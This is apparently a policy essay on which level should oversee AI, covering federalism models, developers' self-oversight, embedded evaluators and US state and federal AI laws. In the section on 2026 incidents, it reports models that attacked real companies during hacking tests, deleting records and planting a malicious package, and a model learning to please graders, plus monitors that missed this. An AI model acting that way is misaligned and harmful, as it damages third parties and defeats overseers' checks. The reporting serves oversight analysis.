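This evidence is old and concerns pollution and taxes, so it only partly applies to AI. Moving a factory is expensive, but an AI developer can often serve the same customers from another jurisdiction. And if a risk depends on the least careful jurisdiction, it can remain even when most jurisdictions maintain their standards. Still, a claim that there is a race to the bottom needs evidence. Good evidence would show that a regulator weakened or abandoned a particular rule because a developer might leave.

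### What a higher level can add

A lower level's failure does not by itself justify moving a decision to a higher level, which might do no better. Oates's 1972 decentralisation theorem gives conditions under which the higher level would do worse: centralising a service saves no money, its effects don't spill over between jurisdictions, and a central government would provide the same amount everywhere. Under these conditions, each jurisdiction should decide for itself. If one city wants strict limits on police use of face recognition and another wants few, a compromise national rule suits neither.

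Oates's theorem depends on the assumption that a central government would set the same rule everywhere. In theory, a well-informed central government could give every city the rule it wanted. Oates thought this unlikely, because a central agency has trouble finding out what people want in each place and faces political pressure to treat everyone alike. The gains from local choice grow as jurisdictions differ more in what they want and in what it costs them. The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to a proposal for a central AI rule that leaves real choices to lower levels.

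When spillovers exist, an official has to weigh them against the cost of uniformity. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, does this for two regions that want different amounts of a public good. The protection that region *i* enjoys is

*Gᵢ = gᵢ + αgⱼ*

where *gᵢ* is its own effort, *gⱼ* is its neighbour's, and *α* is the size of the spillover. If *α* is 0, the neighbour's effort is no help at all. If it is 0.5, a unit of the neighbour's effort is worth half a unit of the region's own. Left to themselves, the regions choose efforts that suit their own preferences but ignore the benefit next door. A central government takes that benefit into account, but sets a single level of effort to suit the average of the two.

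Koethenbuerger shows that local choice is better until spillovers reach a single switching point, and central choice is better beyond it. That point is higher when the regions disagree more. In a simple version of the model with logarithmic preferences, if one region's taste for protection has a weight of 3 and the other's a weight of 2, the centre does better once the spillover *α* passes about 0.23. With weights of 2.75 and 2.25, it does better from about 0.11. A fairly small spillover can therefore justify joint action by countries that already agree about an AI harm, since they lose little by acting together, but countries that disagree strongly need a larger one. The model assumes that both levels of government want what is best for their residents, so it leaves out capture and incompetence.

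Economies of scale are another possible advantage of the higher level. Suppose a thorough test of one AI model costs 2 million euros. If 27 national authorities each run it, they spend 54 million. If one body runs it and each authority spends 0.2 million on local follow-up, the total is 7.4 million. That saves 46.6 million on a single model and frees scarce experts to test others.

The saving depends on how much of the test is the same in every country. A model's ability to help someone make a chemical weapon hardly varies between France and Finland, but whether hiring software discriminates unlawfully may depend on language, the local labour market and national employment law. If local follow-up cost 1.9 million per country, nearly all of the saving would disappear.

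The calculation also does not show that a higher authority must run the test. The 27 could agree to accept each other's results and have one of them test each model, at about the same cost. A single test is not always wise either, because a flaw in it would mislead everyone at once. A second, independent test would raise the total to 9.4 million, still less than a fifth of 54 million. Scale is therefore a strong argument for sharing test results, but a much weaker one for giving one body the sole power to approve models.

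### How separate efforts combine

Spillovers and scale don't account for how jurisdictions' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the total supply of a public good can depend on the smallest contribution or on the largest. Economists had previously assumed that it was the sum of everyone's contributions.

Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a walled city to explain the difference. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, their efforts are additive. If attackers will climb the wall at its lowest point, protection depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, protection is a best-shot good.

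| Type of good | What protection depends on | AI example | Who matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of all efforts | Reducing the total amount of fraud with cloned voices | Everyone, roughly in proportion to size |
| Weakest-link | The smallest effort | Keeping a dangerous model secure when several laboratories hold copies | The least careful holder |
| Best-shot | The largest effort | Finding a way to detect a hidden flaw in a model | The most capable team, if it shares the result |

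Weakest-link risks, where one failure anywhere harms everyone, look like the hardest case for decentralised oversight. Suppose each jurisdiction independently has a 0.95 chance of preventing a failure on its own territory. The chance that all n jurisdictions succeed is 0.95^n, which is about 0.60 for ten jurisdictions and 0.25 for 27. To raise the joint chance for 27 to 0.95, each would need about a 0.998 chance of success.

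The calculation should count only the places where the failure could happen. If only three of the 27 jurisdictions host laboratories with a dangerous model, the chance that all succeed is 0.86. The chance will also be higher than 0.25 if the same good or bad practices spread everywhere, because jurisdictions will then tend to succeed or fail together. A single regulator would still have to secure every site, so putting one in charge doesn't raise the chance from 0.25 to 0.95. It helps only if it secures the sites more reliably than the local regulators did.

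The incentives in weakest-link cases are better than the arithmetic suggests, because a careless jurisdiction lowers its own protection along with everyone else's and cannot rely on its neighbours to make up the difference. In Varian's model, if all participants have the same costs and benefits, the effort they choose for themselves can match what is best for the group. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these incentives in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found, as the theory predicted, that people free rode least with weakest-link goods and most with best-shot ones.

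When participants differ, reliability in Varian's model depends on whoever has the least to gain relative to their costs, which may be a poor country or one that hardly uses AI. Even identical participants can all settle for low effort, because nobody gains by being the only careful one. The experiment in *All It Takes Is One* (2021) made coordination harder by leaving people unsure how much effort would be enough. This uncertainty was especially harmful in the weakest-link version, where nobody could make up for one low contribution, but had no effect on contributions in the additive version. Non-binding pledges helped. Regulators face similar uncertainty, since nobody knows exactly how much security a dangerous model needs, but governments that distrust each other may believe each other's pledges less than people in an experiment do.

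A higher level can therefore often deal with a weakest-link risk by setting a minimum standard and helping the weakest members to meet it. Varian similarly concludes that making one party pay for every failure does not generally produce the right effort in weakest-link cases, so a court or regulator should set a level of due care and charge only those who fell below it. The standard also gives everyone a level of effort to settle on.

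For best-shot goods, 27 countries need not search separately for the same flaw detector if the best team would find it anyway, but every country would like another one to pay for that team. A higher level can fund the search and publish the results. With AI, publication isn't guaranteed because, as Blomquist and colleagues note, some safety research also makes models more capable, and governments may want to keep it from their rivals.

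### The lightest remedy, and a date to revisit it

The lightest intervention is the one that takes the fewest decisions away from the lower level, which may not be the one that costs industry the least. Publishing information and lending staff are the lightest options. They are followed by grants, a duty to recognise other authorities' test results, and minimum standards that lower levels may exceed. Replacing the lower authority altogether is the heaviest.

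The choice should depend on the cause of the failure. If the cause is a spillover, economists often suggest a matching grant, in which the higher level pays a fixed share of what the lower level spends. Agrawal and colleagues explain that this share should rise with the spillover. In the ten-way example, 90% of the benefit goes to outsiders, so a grant might cover 90% of the cost. The jurisdiction would then pay 3 to gain 10, and would adopt the rule willingly and run it in its own way.

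Grants need a higher authority with money, which rules out many international bodies. They also work badly where one jurisdiction's refusal is enough to cause disaster, because any jurisdiction can turn a grant down. In those cases a binding minimum may be the lightest sufficient intervention, and some irreversible harms require a power to halt the activity.

The decision needs a review date because any finding in the procedure can become outdated. The regulator may hire experts, testing may get cheaper, or a model that once needed a large data centre may start to run on a laptop, so that oversight can fail in more places. The official should tie the review to the fact that justified the decision. For example, if a higher body tests models because national authorities lack staff, the reviewers should begin by counting those authorities' staff. Powers without an expiry date tend to stay with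 the body that holds them, so the official should also decide in advance what happens if nobody carries out the review.

Reviews can move powers up as well as down. Blomquist and colleagues describe how nuclear, aviation and food safety rules usually began at local or national level and became international later. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to safety improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards. They suggest a similar "local first" path for AI, which would use existing regulators and keep responsibility clear. This is good advice where governments can recover from accidents and learn from them, but it would be a poor plan for a harm that nobody could repair.

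### Davies's objection: the aim already contains the answer

The legal scholar Gareth Davies (2006), in *Subsidiarity: The Wrong Idea, in the Wrong Place, at the Wrong Time*, argues that all such testing comes too late. When the EU aims to make national laws uniform, that aim already settles the level, because no state can do it alone. He accepts that national agencies can do plenty of other work towards EU goals, such as enforcing many competition, environmental and safety rules. But he reads subsidiarity as taking the goal for granted and settling only who carries it out. Member states may do the EU's work if they are able to, but they have no way to object that the goal isn't worth what they would have to give up.

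He gives two deliberately extreme examples, a single contract code for the whole EU and a single high-school curriculum. The EU has the power to remove obstacles to movement and trade. Different contract laws make it harder for small businesses to sell abroad, and different school systems discourage families from moving. No member state can remove these differences by itself, so both proposals pass the subsidiarity tests. He adds that a law making English the language of the EU would pass too. Most people would say that such laws go much too far, but they could not object to them on grounds of subsidiarity.

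Davies finds it strained to reply that states could deal with the problem "sufficiently", for instance with extra classes for children who have moved. States acting alone can do almost nothing about differences in contract law. Calling their efforts sufficient because a common code would be wrong presents an objection to the goal as a finding about what states can do.

Davies thinks the EU is especially prone to the problem because its treaties define many of its powers by purpose rather than subject. A law may look like a health law, but if its legal purpose is to harmonise national rules, a government's claim that it could protect health equally well is irrelevant, because only the EU can harmonise. Under the Commission's 2005 guidelines, officials likewise defined the problem and the general outcome they wanted before they considered subsidiarity, and the process never explicitly required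 them to consider national autonomy. Davies therefore calls subsidiarity a "masking principle" that makes a centralising system look like a decentralising one. He suggests it suited the Catholic Church better because the Church could assume that everyone shared its goals, whereas the EU has two levels of legitimate lawmakers whose goals sometimes conflict.

Jachtenfuchs and Krisch defend subsidiarity as a starting point but concede that everything depends on how people define the "desired results". It is an open question whether the procedure can meet this objection by describing the harm without naming a level.

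The rule deals with the crudest cases. An official who follows it cannot give "uniform protection" or an end to "fragmented" AI laws as the aim, and must say how the differences between those laws harm people. An Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, similarly argued in 2026 that harmonisation is not an aim in itself.

But neutral wording doesn't resolve Davies's own examples. "Children fall behind when their families move abroad" doesn't mention any level, yet only a shared curriculum would remove the problem completely. The AI equivalent is "developers have to follow 27 different rulebooks". In both cases the harm consists of the difference between jurisdictions, so the aim still determines which level should act, only less visibly.

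It also helps to check whether the harm would still exist if there were only one jurisdiction. Hiring software would still reject older applicants, so preventing that harm can serve as an aim. The cost of following 27 rulebooks would disappear, so reducing it should not be an aim, but it is still a real cost that an official can weigh in the added-value test against the benefits of letting countries choose differently. Anyone proposing a single AI rulebook would then need to show that the savings are worth more than the local choices it removes.

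The result also depends on how the official defines success. If the aim is that no hiring system ever discriminates, cities, countries and the EU will all fail, so the official should hold both levels to the same standard. Too narrow an aim can bias the test toward the lower level. A state that aims only to protect its own residents will find that it regulates its AI developers well, because it has ignored the effects on everyone else.

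Since either side can word the statement of harm in its own favor, the lower authority should be able to write its own version, and the official should run the tests on both. The wording made no difference if both versions lead to the same level. If they lead to different levels, the two sides disagree about what oversight is for, and elected politicians should settle that openly before anyone runs an efficiency test.

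Davies also raises a problem that no wording can solve. Even if a harm is real and only the higher level can prevent it, the loss of self-government may outweigh the benefit. His remedy is what lawyers call "true proportionality". A court would ask whether a measure works and whether it goes further than necessary, and then whether its benefits justify its effect on the member states. He admits this would be difficult, because the treaty mentions only necessity, judges dislike ranking one policy above another, and governments would plead cultural attachments that nobody can easily check.

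Those are mostly difficulties for courts. Ministers and legislators deciding which level should hold a power over AI routinely weigh competing interests, and they can do so here by comparing the lightest intervention with doing nothing. A single European rulebook for AI in schools might save software companies money and still not be worth what parents and teachers would lose. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a country's freedom to store its copy with weak security should count for very little.

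## What can be left to AI companies

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are closer than anyone else to many of the risks those models create. If developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sit below the state, and whoever wants to move an oversight power upwards has to justify the move, then developers seem to start with an advantage, because a regulator would first have to show that they can't oversee themselves. Leo XIV, however, denies that developers sit below the state.

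### Is a developer a lower level?

The argument that an AI company is an intermediate body starts from Pius XI's support for self-governing industries. A company is an association that people form to do something together, so it could count as one. On this reading, a developer may test its models and write its own safety rules until someone shows that it does these things badly. The state supervises and helps where the company lacks the means, for instance by lending it experts on biological weapons.

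Subsidiarity suits a small firm that sells hiring software better than it suits a frontier developer. Even as Pius XI described it, the principle fits a single company only loosely, because the self-governing bodies he had in mind joined employers and workers across a whole industry, while a company answers to its shareholders.

In paragraph 71 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that in the digital revolution "the highest level is not the State" but the large economic and technological actors that hold de facto power over everyday life. They monopolise expertise, data and decisions, and they determine who gets access, what people see and what economic opportunities they have. Near the start of the letter, he observes that private companies, often transnational, now drive innovation with more resources than many governments have. He therefore asks of them what earlier popes asked of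 the state. They must not impose their processes from above opaquely and unilaterally, and they owe the people below them independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and a means of recourse.

In paragraph 72, Leo XIV gives states and transnational institutions the job of ensuring fair rules, so that schools, local communities and associations have a voice in choices about employment, services and data. He does not want a handful of actors to dictate these choices and calls for cooperation that makes the various levels jointly responsible.

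Fortunato (2026), in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, makes a similar argument from political economy. Developers' decisions about model design, access and pricing now have consequences that used to be the responsibility of democratic institutions, but the companies answer mainly to shareholders. He also points out that the present arrangement assumes a few firms will keep the best models to themselves. If models became cheap and widely available, Leo XIV's description of these companies as a highest level could become outdated.

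The two readings differ on who has the burden of proof. A regulator that demands a developer's test results has to justify the demand if the developer is a lower body, but the developer has to justify withholding them if it is a higher body.

For frontier developers the second reading is more accurate, although a developer can be both above a school and below a ministry. Neither reading gives a company the protection that a town can claim. A town's authority comes from the people it governs, who can vote the council out, whereas the people a model harms have no vote in the company that built it. The argument from self-government therefore gives developers very little support, and they have to rely on the argument from knowledge, which officials can check one function at a time.

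### Where companies are strong and where they are weak

A lower authority can fall short in will, expertise, access or legal reach. Developers have plenty of expertise and access, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two steps that an outside regulator would have struggled to take. In February the company discarded three days of training on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one, which suggested that it was learning to please whoever graded it. In April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for defects and reinstated those only after fixing them.

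Legal reach is simple. A developer has full control over its own systems and none over its rivals'.

Whether companies are willing to check their own work is a harder question. Anthropic reported that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. A company that falls behind its competitors while it checks its work has a reason to check less. Anthropic says it can put safety ahead of speed within its own company, but it thinks slowing the whole field requires coordination between industry and government.

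Companies also have a conflict of interest when they judge their own safety. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of models automating research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A staff survey about model use provided little evidence, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

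Anthropic's August report had a related problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the company that the risk was low, but found it plausible that its models had already crossed its own early warning threshold. A developer that judges whether it has crossed a threshold it set itself will usually prefer to find that it hasn't.

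### Four jobs inside the company

The EU tries to reduce these weaknesses by telling developers how to organise themselves. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 8, companies that sign up have to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models:

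- *Risk oversight* means supervising how the company manages risk. A board committee might do this.
- *Risk ownership* means managing the risks themselves, and usually falls to the executives who run the work that creates them.
- *Risk support and monitoring* means helping those executives and checking on them. A chief risk officer with no part in developing the models could take it on.
- *Risk assurance* means telling the board whether the whole system works, which is a job for internal or external auditors.

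The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment and provides a detailed checklist. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because companies most need clarification there. The commitment also requires developers to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Each company has to describe how it allocates the responsibilities in the safety framework it writes under the Code.

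This is a light intervention, because the work stays in the company and the Code only requires that particular people be responsible for it. That should help when two teams each leave a risk to the other. It does much less to reduce the conflict of interest, because the company may employ everyone who holds the four jobs, so a board that wants reassurance can still get it from its own staff.

Anthropic's incidents in 2026 show why the allocation also has to cover work that a company hires others to do. If a contractor runs a dangerous test, the company needs to know which of its own executives is responsible for the risk.

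### What companies found in 2026, and when

Anthropic reported the first three of its four incidents on 30 July, after the search that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted. In all four, a model was attempting a "capture the flag" exercise, which involves breaking into a fictional target and retrieving a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environments, built by an outside partner called Irregular, were connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

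In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository that Python programmers use to share and install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on with the attack, so the first outcome may have been luck. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

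Anthropic's ordinary oversight caught none of these incidents at the time. Its pre-release tests had not shown that a model might behave this badly. It monitored some high-risk tests live but mostly checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. It admits that the largest gap was in tests run by outside partners. It had relied mainly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

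The incidents took months to come to light. The earliest of the three disclosed in July had happened in April (Willison, 2026). The first search missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic came across its transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, so the prospect of outside scrutiny helped before METR had investigated anything. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

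Anthropic's first explanation was also wrong, or at least too generous. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were misreading evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but one monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's reasoning.

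Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google also confirmed one, according to The Indian Express's September report *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, and most of them dated from May or June. The public therefore heard about many of them months late, as did at least one government. Australia learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its portals in June.

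Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies. A developer that searches hard and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither, and outsiders cannot count the cases a company never looked for.

Still, Anthropic was able to do the monitoring. It had kept the records but had no reason to search them until a competitor supplied one, and it then found three incidents within about two weeks. This points to a duty to search and report by a deadline. It is a weak argument for giving the testing to somebody else, because a government tester had trouble with the same model. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's own tests, for which the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

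### Outside assessors on company premises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a middle course in which every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical argument for this. Outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. But a model can cause trouble while the company is still training it or using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitors and procedures. Testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development.

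Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. The company cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

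OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations. Apollo Research is looking at whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR is examining misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

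| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff | Agreed areas only, for six staff over four months | A handful of models and selected tests and records, for six weeks |
| Publication | Its conclusions, with no company veto | Two reports, but staff conversations only if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo can confirm the finding independently | One report, on released models only |
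| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for some sensitive findings | OpenAI can request them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

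The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most damaging of these terms. One of the four Anthropic incidents involved such a model. If Transluce found something similar at OpenAI, it could tell the company and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't tell the public.

Redactions can matter a great deal even when a company has no veto over an assessor's conclusions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the argument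 on trust.

Outside review had gone better earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and except where the report noted otherwise, no redaction was important to its conclusions. The difference may lie in the subject. Rivals would especially like to know how much AI speeds up a company's research, so the most commercially valuable evidence is also the hardest to publish.

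OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. Without a fixed limit, though, a company could block publication by delaying it indefinitely.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the people it examines. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

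METR's record partly answers the objection that it is too close to Anthropic, because it has said publicly that one of the company's risk reports was inadequate and that the company may have crossed its own threshold. The objection that METR lacks authority is much stronger. METR is there only because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors away when it dislikes their findings, because their powers come from the law.

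A law could fix much of this while leaving the assessors inside the companies. It could give assessors a right of access that the developer can't withdraw, and require them to send their full report to a regulator as well as to the company's board. The developer could still keep trade secrets out of the public version, but a regulator with the power to act would see any evidence of danger the assessors reported.

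### What can stay with the company

Testing and internal monitoring can stay with frontier developers, because nobody else can yet do them as well. In return, a developer's testing and monitoring should cover its internal models and its contractors' tests, in addition to the products it sells. The developer should keep its transcripts, search them on a schedule, and let outside assessors choose some of what they examine.

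The company should also handle the first response to an incident, since it can shut a model down fastest. But someone outside the company should set the deadline for telling the people affected. That deadline should run from the first sign of unauthorised access, because a company may take weeks to understand what it has found.

Developers can write their own detailed safety procedures, but where a threshold triggers stronger safeguards, an outside body should judge whether the company has crossed it. A developer's decision to stop a model should always stand, and for most products its decision to go ahead can stand too. If a mistake could cause irreparable harm, however, the developer's approval should not be enough, and a public authority also needs the power to halt the model.

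Enforcement and redress belong outside the company, because companies can't be relied on to fine themselves. A company can hear a complaint first, but the person who made it needs an outside body to take it to afterwards.

If Leo XIV is right that developers are the higher level, they also owe help to the bodies below them. When a diagnostic model begins to fail in one hospital, its developer should warn the others that use it. A company that makes hiring software has a similar duty to the employers who buy it. The company can test the software for age discrimination itself, without outside inspectors stationed in its offices, as long as it gives those employers the results and a regulator can ask for the data.

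## Dividing oversight between cities, states and Washington

When an oversight power has to be held outside the company, a federation must decide which of its governments should hold it. The United States has no subsidiarity clause, and its courts do not ask, as courts in Germany and Canada sometimes do, whether the states could have managed a task before upholding a national law. But American politicians spent much of 2026 arguing about that question.

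### What the Constitution has instead

The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, every power that the Constitution does not give to the federal government or deny to the states. States therefore need no permission to regulate AI. But Congress's power over interstate commerce covers almost any AI product, so the amendment does little to protect a state's AI law once Congress legislates.

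A federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them. Congress does not have to show that the states have fallen short or that it would do better. A state can regulate first, but doing it well gives the state no legal right to continue if Congress pre-empts its law.

The Constitution also limits state laws that burden interstate commerce, even when Congress has not acted. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, and a court can strike down a law whose burden on commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. States still have a lot of room. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

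Cities have the weakest position. The Constitution does not mention them, and a state can usually take back the powers it has given them.

### Three states, one template

California enacted SB 53 in 2025, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems. New York has since passed and amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted a third such law in July 2026.

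The three laws are very similar, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm DWT. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models before deploying them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The laws define catastrophic risk as a danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only Illinois requires annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

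All three states will also let a developer comply through a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent to their own. Illinois adds that the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous as its own. These provisions are close to a subsidiarity clause, except that the lower level of government wrote them. Congress can pre-empt the states without showing that a federal standard would be equivalent to theirs.

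### Colorado and the president's order

Colorado legislated on a different problem, the use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Its 2024 law would have required developers and users of such systems to guard against discrimination, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the law violated free speech and equal protection, was too vague, and burdened interstate commerce. The Justice Department joined the case, objecting that the law made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

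In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which dropped the anti-discrimination duties. According to the National Law Review, this made many of xAI's claims moot. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may not be able to enforce it then. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that he agreed not to enforce either law until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after the state finishes its rules, which were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October.

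The Justice Department's intervention followed Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, in which President Trump told it to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the intervention was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order.

A president can direct government lawyers to sue and agencies to use the powers Congress has given them, such as attaching conditions to some grants. But he cannot repeal a state law, and his order does not pre-empt one. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule made under one, or a court judgment that the state law is unconstitutional.

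Going to court is slow and uncertain, as a case in Minnesota shows. The state banned AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued there too, with the Justice Department's support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI has appealed.

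These cases do little to settle which level of government should regulate AI. If Minnesota's ban violates free speech, Congress couldn't pass the same ban either, and the federal government must also respect equal protection. Of xAI's main claims in the two cases, only the interstate-commerce claim against Colorado concerns the division of power between governments.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress could settle the matter, and its proposals have changed a lot in six months. In June, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have pre-empted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte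 has not formally joined her version.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares an earlier proposal with two newer ones. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
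| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Federal safety standards, with power to block release |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, but is still a discussion draft. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, as this one does in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

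### The governors' division

On 22 November the bipartisan National Governors Association published principles that it hopes will guide the incoming Congress. The association's chair, Wes Moore of Maryland, singles out workers, consumers and children as people governors must protect in its *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026).

*'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how governors want to divide oversight. The federal government would deal with national and international risks as companies develop AI. States would protect their residents and govern how people and organisations use AI in areas of state responsibility. The governors also want federal and state rules to avoid duplicating or contradicting each other, and they asked Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

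Much of this division passes the subsidiarity test. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon creates large risks across state lines. States also lack the classified intelligence that a good evaluation of the model may need, and one federal evaluation could serve all fifty states. The insufficiency and added-value tests therefore both favour Washington.

States are well suited to oversee hiring software because most of the harm falls on people who live near the employer, and states already have courts and agencies that hear discrimination complaints. Connecticut recently made explicit that an employer's use of an automated system is not a defense against a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

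The division is less clear when a state can protect its residents only by making companies change a product, because a state rule about use can then easily become a national rule about design. Minnesota's ban protects people from fake nude images, which clearly belongs on the governors' list for states, but to comply, a company has to alter its image generator or block users in Minnesota. Colorado's new chatbot law has a similar effect. It makes operators estimate their users' ages, and an operator may find it simpler to do that everywhere.

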